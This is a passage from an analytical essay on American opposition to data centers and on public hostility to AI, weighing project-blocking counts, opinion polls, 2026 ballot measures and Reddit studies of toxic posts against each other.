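Its staff search local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They call a project "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition, and "delayed" if something has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

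| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Projects | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–March 2025 | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed | 142 |
| Late March–June 2025 | $98 billion | 20 | 188 |
| All of 2025 | $152 billion or $156 billion | dozens | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | about $130 billion | at least 75 | 833 |

Both totals for 2025 come from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*. By either total, the spring quarter accounts for more than three-fifths of the year's value, even though the firm says opposition became a national force in the second half. A few huge projects can make up most of a dollar total, so the number of projects is a better guide to how often residents succeed. Fortune (2026) gives the last two counts of opposition groups. The growth in these groups is probably real but overstated, because the first count covered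 only 28 states and later ones covered more.

Projects counted as "blocked or delayed" were also not necessarily canceled, as the firm's first report shows. The largest blocked project, which made up $14 billion of the $18 billion total, was a plan by the developer Tract near Phoenix. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, with the support of a local mayor. The delayed projects include a $3 billion campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had approved five months before the count ended, and a $750 million campus in Fort Worth that the city council had also approved. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape," since projects are also delayed by waits for power, equipment and financing.

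The better figure for cancellations comes from Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site Heatmap. It found at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 because of local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, a little over 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035. These cancellations were too small to have slowed the industry much in 2025.

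### National opinion moved later

In August 2025, the month of the Tucson vote, Heatmap asked registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) reports that 44% would support one and 42% would oppose it. A December poll found that most people were barely paying attention to the subject, according to *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025). The residents who packed hearings in 2025 were therefore ahead of national opinion and unrepresentative of it that summer.

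They would have been right a year later. Three pollsters have each repeated a question about local data centers, and all three found a steep rise in opposition.

| Pollster | What people judged | Earlier opposition | Latest opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A data center near where they live | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026) | about 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
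| Public First for Politico | A data center within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 41% (July 2026) |

NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that Heatmap used the same wording throughout. Heatmap's 33-point rise in a year is the largest shift in any poll question discussed so far, about four times the rise Gallup recorded between 2025 and 2026 in the share who think AI does more harm than good.

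The level of opposition is harder to determine than the trend. Gallup asked about data centers for the first time in March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% opposed one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. The Annenberg survey from about the same time found 49% opposed and 21% in favor, but it let people say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers. Among people who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's, so the middle option explains nearly all of the gap.

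### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio towns banned data centers outright, while Defiance and three others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory or only imposed a pause. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results that limited data centers and one that favored them in 2026 through November 13.

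The exception was Harwood, where voters rejected, by 325 to 105, an amendment that would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing for large developments. The amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital project. The mayor, who opposed it, said the vote was not a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

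On December 1, voters in a second town, Clarksville, Arkansas, also supported a data center, letting their government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a project already under construction, as Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Both towns' projects were well advanced before the vote, so people may have felt that it was too late to object, or they may have begun to benefit financially, but two cases are too few to tell which.

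The 46-to-1 record is also less representative than it looks, because measures reach the ballot mostly where a project has alarmed people or where officials expect one. Towns that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote. Still, the voters cast secret ballots and had to live with the result, which in many cases was binding. These votes are much better evidence of what residents of those towns wanted than a count of petitions or protest groups.

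### Ordinary opposition or hostility to AI

Americans have fought landfills, highways and power lines for decades. Egan, writing for the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources, argues that communities oppose data centers over land, water, noise, light and electricity prices, the same reasons they opposed fracking and wind farms.

The reasons opponents give mostly support this. When Gallup asked them in April 2026 to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Only 14% expressed a negative view of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). If 71% of adults are opposed, those critics of AI make up about one adult in ten. Koyama and colleagues found something similar in 243 Reddit posts against data centers, of which 43% were mainly about resources and 34% about secrecy and the approval process. However, their method favors that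 result, because they told the AI model that sorted the posts to count any worry about water or electricity as opposition.

Opposition from both parties is another sign of ordinary local politics. Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects by March 2025 were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

A November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people compared data centers with other large buildings. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below e-commerce warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). People's opinions depended most on whether they expected the area to become a better or worse place to live. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political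 scientist who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other industrial projects.

That result is from 2025, and data centers have since become less popular than facilities that are more dangerous. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 71% opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. A summer 2026 poll by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants more data centers, asked about ten kinds of development. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that data centers came last, with 26% support, compared with 35% for a power plant or electrical infrastructure. It seems unlikely that noise and water use alone explain why more people oppose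 a data center than a reactor.

Some opposition to data centers may be opposition to AI. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia randomly assigned people to judge a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but used the data center to judge the AI industry. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would do so once safety rules were attached. AI safety rules would not protect the water supply, so the drop suggests that AI was part of the objection. But the AI Policy Institute campaigns for such rules, and its question may have prompted the worry by first describing a center without them.

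Another explanation is cost. People who are anxious about their electricity bills could reasonably prefer a power plant to a data center, because the plant adds electricity and the data center consumes it. Mike Greenfield, whose firm runs Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs."

Opposition to local data centers does not seem to come mainly from dislike of AI, because heavy users of AI oppose them almost as often as non-users do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 60% of heavy users were opposed, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The two groups differed much more on AI itself, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to harm the country. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to data centers also rose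 by 12 points while expectations of AI stayed flat, so growing dislike of AI can't explain the rise.

Mentioning AI in a poll question about data centers doesn't seem to change the answers much. Gallup asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence," while Annenberg asked about new data centers in general, and their results matched once the middle option was removed. The comparison is rough because Annenberg's survey was largely about AI, so its respondents may have had AI in mind anyway.

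Many opponents would also accept a data center in exchange for money. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, which fits people who expect a local nuisance and want compensation. But 22% would accept nothing below $1 million, and some of them may object on principle, whether to AI or to the loss of the land.

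Hostility to AI probably adds to the opposition, although concerns about water, power and land explain most of it. People's stated reasons may understate the role of AI, because someone who dislikes AI and wants to win a zoning vote has a better chance by talking about the aquifer. Researchers could measure that role with a split-sample survey, telling half the respondents that a proposed building will train AI models and the other half that it will store hospital records, with the same noise, water use and power demand in both cases.

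## What angry posts online show about wider opinion

Anyone can insult AI online in a few seconds, whereas residents who fought data centers had to sit through hearings. Angry posts are therefore the most plentiful sign of hostility toward AI and one of the hardest to interpret. Researchers have studied them mainly on Reddit, a website where volunteers run thousands of communities, each about one subject and with a name that begins with "r/", such as r/antiai.

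### Three studies of Reddit

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 online communities, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four defend it, two are for debate between the two sides, and four, including r/ChatGPT, are for general discussion of AI. The team discarded posts with little or no text, leaving about 336,000, and used an AI model to classify each one as toxic or not. Toxic meant rude or unreasonable enough to make a reader want to leave. In the 21 communities that oppose, defend or debate AI, 30.0% of posts were classified as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

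The number of posts grew much faster than the share that was toxic. Text posts in the 21 communities rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share was 24.3% in 2023 and 30.3% in 2024, and from 2024 on it stayed between about 27% and 35% every month. In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the 21 communities rose by 141% that month, but the toxic share hardly changed.

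When the share of angry posts holds steady, their number still grows with the total. At these rates, the 21 communities produced about 30 toxic posts in January 2023 and about 1,400 in January 2026. A regular reader could easily conclude that people had become angrier, when the main change was that they were posting more.

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) measured trust and distrust rather than rudeness. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, they searched 39 communities about AI and related technology and found 230,576 posts from November 2022 to June 2025 that mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their AI model classed 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Trust was slightly more common than distrust throughout the period.

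The third study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), tracked opinions of particular products in 668,063 posts from 20 communities about chatbots and the companies that make them. Among posts that named a single product or company, a model rated 38% negative and 20% positive. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, almost entirely because the neutral share fell. Over a slightly shorter period, the negative share of posts about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, fell from 49% to 27%.

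### How the choice of communities decides the result

The measured share of toxic posts about AI on Reddit depends on which communities are sampled, even when nobody's opinion changes. Among Zhang's text posts, it is 9.4% when all the posts are pooled, 17.2% with equal numbers from the conflict communities and the general ones, and 30.0% in the conflict communities only. The pooled figure is low mainly because 46% of the posts came from r/ChatGPT.

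How researchers pick posts within a community matters too. Zhang and colleagues first considered searching for terms such as "AI slop" and "clanker," but in a test their strictest search found only 113 of 382 posts from the conflict communities. People who join a community to argue about AI often don't need to name the subject.

The type of community also affects what a negative post means. Most of the trust and distrust that Pessianzadeh and colleagues found was about whether a chatbot works. Their examples include a student who made a physics cheat sheet with ChatGPT (trust) and a user who complained that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions (distrust). Neither writer gave an opinion on whether AI is good for society.

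Some negative posts come from people who like AI a lot. Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the negative share of posts rose by 10.3 points, partly because the company had replaced GPT-4o, an older model that some people relied on for work or thought of as a companion. The negative share rose by 16 points around the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So many people tried to use R1 that it kept failing, and they complained. Someone who only counted negative posts would mistake both increases for hostility to AI.

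Much of the anger in the conflict communities is aimed at other people. Posts were at least as likely to be toxic in communities that defend AI (35.6%) as in those that oppose it (29.1%), though nearly all of the defenders' posts came from one community, r/DefendingAIArt. Two-thirds of the defenders' toxic posts attacked opponents of AI. In the anti-AI communities, 46.5% of toxic posts attacked AI's supporters, which is about 14% of all posts there (0.291 × 0.465). These users may dislike AI, but their anger was often a response to insults from other people.

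### How often the labels are wrong

Each team checked its AI model against human labels for a sample of posts. The table shows how well the human labelers agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It also gives the model's F1 score, which is 1 at best and falls when the model misses posts that belong in a category or includes posts that don't.

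| Study | Posts people labelled | Agreement among people | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 766 | 0.69 (conflict communities) | 0.76 (toxic posts) |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 2,227 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 150 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The 30.0% figure is more reliable than an F1 score of 0.76 might suggest, because the errors of Zhang's model nearly cancelled out. The model missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had labeled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. In the sample from the conflict communities, people labeled 105 of 382 posts toxic and the model labeled 108. In the general communities, the model flagged 3.1% of the sample and people flagged 1.8%, so the gap between the two kinds of community is, if anything, wider than Zhang's headline numbers suggest. The model is much less reliable for judging any single post.

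The lead of trust over distrust is much less certain. People who labelled posts by hand for Pessianzadeh and colleagues found distrust in 979 and trust in 812, while the model found more trust than distrust in the full collection. The model's mistakes can't explain the difference, because it undercounted trust and slightly overcounted distrust on the posts used to test it. More likely, the hand-labelled posts were not typical. People put 17% of them in the "neither" category, while the model put 41% of the full collection there. With that much uncertainty, a five-point lead doesn't show which feeling was more common, even in these 39 communities.

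Rahimzadeh's team tested its model on only 150 posts, so the true error rate could be several points better or worse. That uncertainty is too small to explain the rise in negative posts about OpenAI. If changing slang had made the model's ratings harsher over time, its ratings of posts about Anthropic would also have become more negative, but they became less negative. Some of the posts may have been written by chatbots, which the team had no reliable way to detect. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also warn that people who discuss chatbots on Reddit are probably more technical than most users, and that the results do not measure public opinion.

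### Why posts misrepresent people

A small share of social media users write most of the political posts. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel as saying that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets. AEI's *The Twitter electorate isn't the real electors* cites a 2020 Pew survey in which 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political or social issues, and 9% said they often did. These figures are about politics in general, and posting about AI may be more or less concentrated.

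A made-up group of 100 people shows how much this can distort. Ten of them write 97% of the posts, and eight of those ten dislike AI. Among the other 90, only 30 dislike it. The group's real level of dislike is 38%, but the share of posts written by people who dislike AI is

0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × (30/90) ≈ 0.79

or 79%. If the ten heavy posters were enthusiasts, the same arithmetic would make the group look much fonder of AI than it is.

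Some people stay silent because they find the discussion unpleasant. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen invited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in 2024 (*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, 2025). Only 331 of them commented. Those who thought the discussions toxic were more likely to write nothing, but among those who did write, the people who saw the most toxicity wrote the most. Paying participants $2 for each day they commented narrowed the gap between heavy and light posters, but reminding them to be civil did not.

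Websites also distort the picture by giving more prominence to posts that draw reactions. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, notes that the posts people react to most may not represent what users think. Van Bavel told Yang, Young and Vela in a 2024 interview for PBS that people with extreme beliefs post the most and also spread one another's posts. Approval may encourage them further, since people in the Reddit experiment wrote more after their comments had earned more upvotes than downvotes.

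Readers also overestimate how angry the writers are. Brady, a psychologist, asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they posted and asked other people to judge the outrage in the same posts. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, this error made whole groups seem angrier than they were.

The result is a false picture of what most people think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A 2024 paper by Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, excerpted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, compares social media to a funhouse mirror. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* explains that the pattern of who follows whom can be enough to cause this false picture. If ten people in a group of 1,000 campaign against AI, and theirs are the only accounts the other 990 follow, those 990 will see feeds full of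 opposition even if none of them objects to AI.

Researchers have measured how people misjudge public opinion on other subjects. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covers 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people overestimated how many others there were skeptical about climate change, by amounts ranging from about 7.5 points in Indonesia to 21 in Brazil. Pollsters could measure this for AI by asking Americans to guess how many others are more concerned than excited about it, then comparing the guesses with Pew's figure.

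Reporters and researchers, like ordinary readers, can draw wrong conclusions about public opinion from social media posts. Oswald, Schulz and three other social scientists argue in *The Tip of the Iceberg* that posts are the small visible part of public opinion and that scholars, too, misjudge the rest from them. According to Iyer, they also warn that these errors can reach people who don't use social media and even influence legislators.

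### How many Americans one community could represent

The community r/antiai got its first post in March 2025 and had 47,035 posts within 15 months. That sounds like a movement. Suppose, generously, that each post came from a different American adult. The United States has about 267 million adults, so the share who had posted would be

47,035 / 267,000,000 ≈ 0.00018

or just under 0.02%, about one adult in 5,700. The real share must be smaller, because regulars post many times and people all over the world use Reddit. If the average author posted five times and half of the authors were American, the community would have heard from about 4,700 Americans, or one adult in 57,000.

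The calculation leaves out people, possibly many, who read or comment without starting a post. It is also not evidence that everyone else disagrees. In a Pew survey in June 2025, about half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI. That share represents more than 130 million people, nearly all of whom have never posted on r/antiai. Pew's random sample of 5,023 people is a better guide to national opinion than 47,035 posts from a self-selected group.

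### How much an angry post should change your mind

Suppose you think it equally likely that public opinion has recently turned against AI and that it hasn't. You then open an app and find furious posts about AI. You would almost certainly see such posts if opinion had turned (say, a 95% chance), but you would very probably see them even if it hadn't (say, 85%). The 21 conflict communities produced about 45 toxic posts a day in January 2026, counting attacks from both camps, and posts that provoke people are the most likely to reach you.

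Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that opinion has turned, given that you saw anger:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Your belief should therefore rise only from 50% to 53%, because the anger was likely in either case. The 95% and 85% are guesses, but any two numbers that close together would give a similar result.

Seeing more angry posts tells you less than it seems to. Ten of them would raise the chance that opinion has turned from 50% to 75% if each were independent evidence, but they aren't, because the same few people may have written them and the same software picked them for you. Seeing no angry posts would be more informative. The probability of that is 5% if opinion has turned and 15% if it hasn't, so it would lower the chance that opinion has turned from 50% to 25%.

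Angry posts are strong evidence of a shift in opinion only where they would be unlikely without one. If the chance of seeing them without a shift were 20% instead of 85%, the same calculation would give an 83% probability that opinion had shifted. Anger about AI in a gardening forum or a parish newsletter would therefore be stronger evidence than anger in r/antiai.

### A loud minority or a majority?

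Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, a self-published British book about the creative industries, argue that a vocal minority fiercely opposes AI while a silent majority of professionals and consumers embraces it. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses AI tools in its productions. The book cites research on how concentrated posting is, heavy use of AI software, international surveys favorable to AI, and the failure of online boycotts. In 2024, for example, people called for a boycott of the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* because it contained three AI-generated images, but the film still broke records for its distributor.

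This evidence supports the narrower claim that online threats often don't hurt sales. Many ticket buyers may not have known about the images, and others may have disliked them and gone anyway. The book also reports that people had made 22 billion images and other files with Adobe's Firefly tools by April 2025. But a few heavy users could have made most of those files, just as a few people can write most of the posts on a topic. In the survey it cites that is most favorable to AI, 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, which is weak evidence of what Americans think.

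Some of the book's figures are evidence against the idea that a silent majority is content with AI. In an annual survey of video game developers, the share who thought generative AI was bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, but the share who personally used it was 36% in both 2025 and 2026. Because these are survey answers rather than public posts, social media can't have amplified them.

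Krugman rejects the view that hostility to AI comes from a loud minority, citing a Pew survey in which far more adults expected AI to harm society than to help it. He argues that the dislike should be widespread because AI companies told the public their products would destroy jobs, partly to impress investors, and because many people now feel they can't avoid AI at work or in a search engine. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, goes further. He cites a long list of polls, argues that "every available measure" points the same way, and calls the result a collapse of public opinion.

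Polls show that people who don't post angrily about AI generally don't approve of it either. In 2025, only about one in ten adults gave Pew or Gallup the answer favorable to AI, and excluding the angry posters would barely change the results. Suppose 2% of adults post angrily about AI and all of them are among the 50% who told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Among the other 98%, the concerned share would be 48/98, or 49%.

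People who don't post about AI aren't necessarily hostile to it, since most people in Gallup's 2025 poll saw equal amounts of harm and good in AI. Using AI without complaint doesn't imply approval either. Alberto reports that excitement fell by 18 points between 2025 and 2026 among daily AI users aged 14 to 29.

The majority view is right that opinion leans negative but overstates how many people are critical and how quickly that number has grown. In a May 2026 Politico poll, 43% of adults said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 33% said the opposite, so critics outnumbered supporters but were not a majority. The shares of negative responses in Pew's and Gallup's tracking polls were about the same in 2026 as in 2023.

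The two sides are largely answering different questions. Woodbridge and O'Hare are right that people who attack AI online are a tiny minority, and Krugman is right that far more people view AI negatively than positively. But it is a mistake to infer that everyone who worries about AI is as angry as the people posting on r/antiai.

### When online anger predicts wider change

The volume of angry posts has been a poor guide to national opinion so far. Between January 2023 and January 2026, monthly posts in the conflict communities grew 38-fold, while the concerned share in Pew's surveys was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. The tone of posts has also been a poor guide. Negative posts about OpenAI became more common from late 2022 on, but the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and May 2025. Posts about Anthropic became friendlier as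 YouGov's polls became more negative.

Anger online is better evidence of wider opinion when it spreads to people who didn't come to complain. In the four general communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, the toxic share stayed below 8% in every month, so by that measure anger had not spread much by mid-2026. But toxicity is a crude measure because it leaves out polite criticism. A calm post from a longtime ChatGPT user who has decided to stop using it would be stronger evidence than another insult.

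Online anger is also better evidence of wider opinion when people sign their names and ask for something specific. In 2025 Taylor Frazier McCollum, a resident of Prince George's County, Maryland, posted a petition against a data center planned for the site of a former shopping mall. According to Alberto, it drew more than 20,000 signatures in two weeks, and in September the county executive paused all data center development. The signatures equaled about 2% of the county's nearly one million residents. That is over 100 times the share of American adults that r/antiai could represent on the most generous count. Some signers may have lived elsewhere, but officials had good reason to take the number seriously.

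Online campaigns like McCollum's were an early sign of the national swing against data centers, and may have helped cause it by giving reporters a conflict to cover. But people remember the petitions that came before a change in opinion and forget the ones that led nowhere, so a fair test of whether petitions predict such changes would have to count both.

Online anger may also be an early sign of change among the people most likely to post. Reddit's users are younger on average than the public, and adults under 30 were the group whose views of AI most clearly worsened during 2025. Readers can't confirm the connection from the posts, because they don't give the writer's age.

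Researchers could learn more from the posts by following the same accounts over time. If people who praised AI in 2023 were criticizing it by 2025, an influx of angry newcomers could not explain the change. None of the three Reddit studies tracked how individual users' opinions of AI changed.
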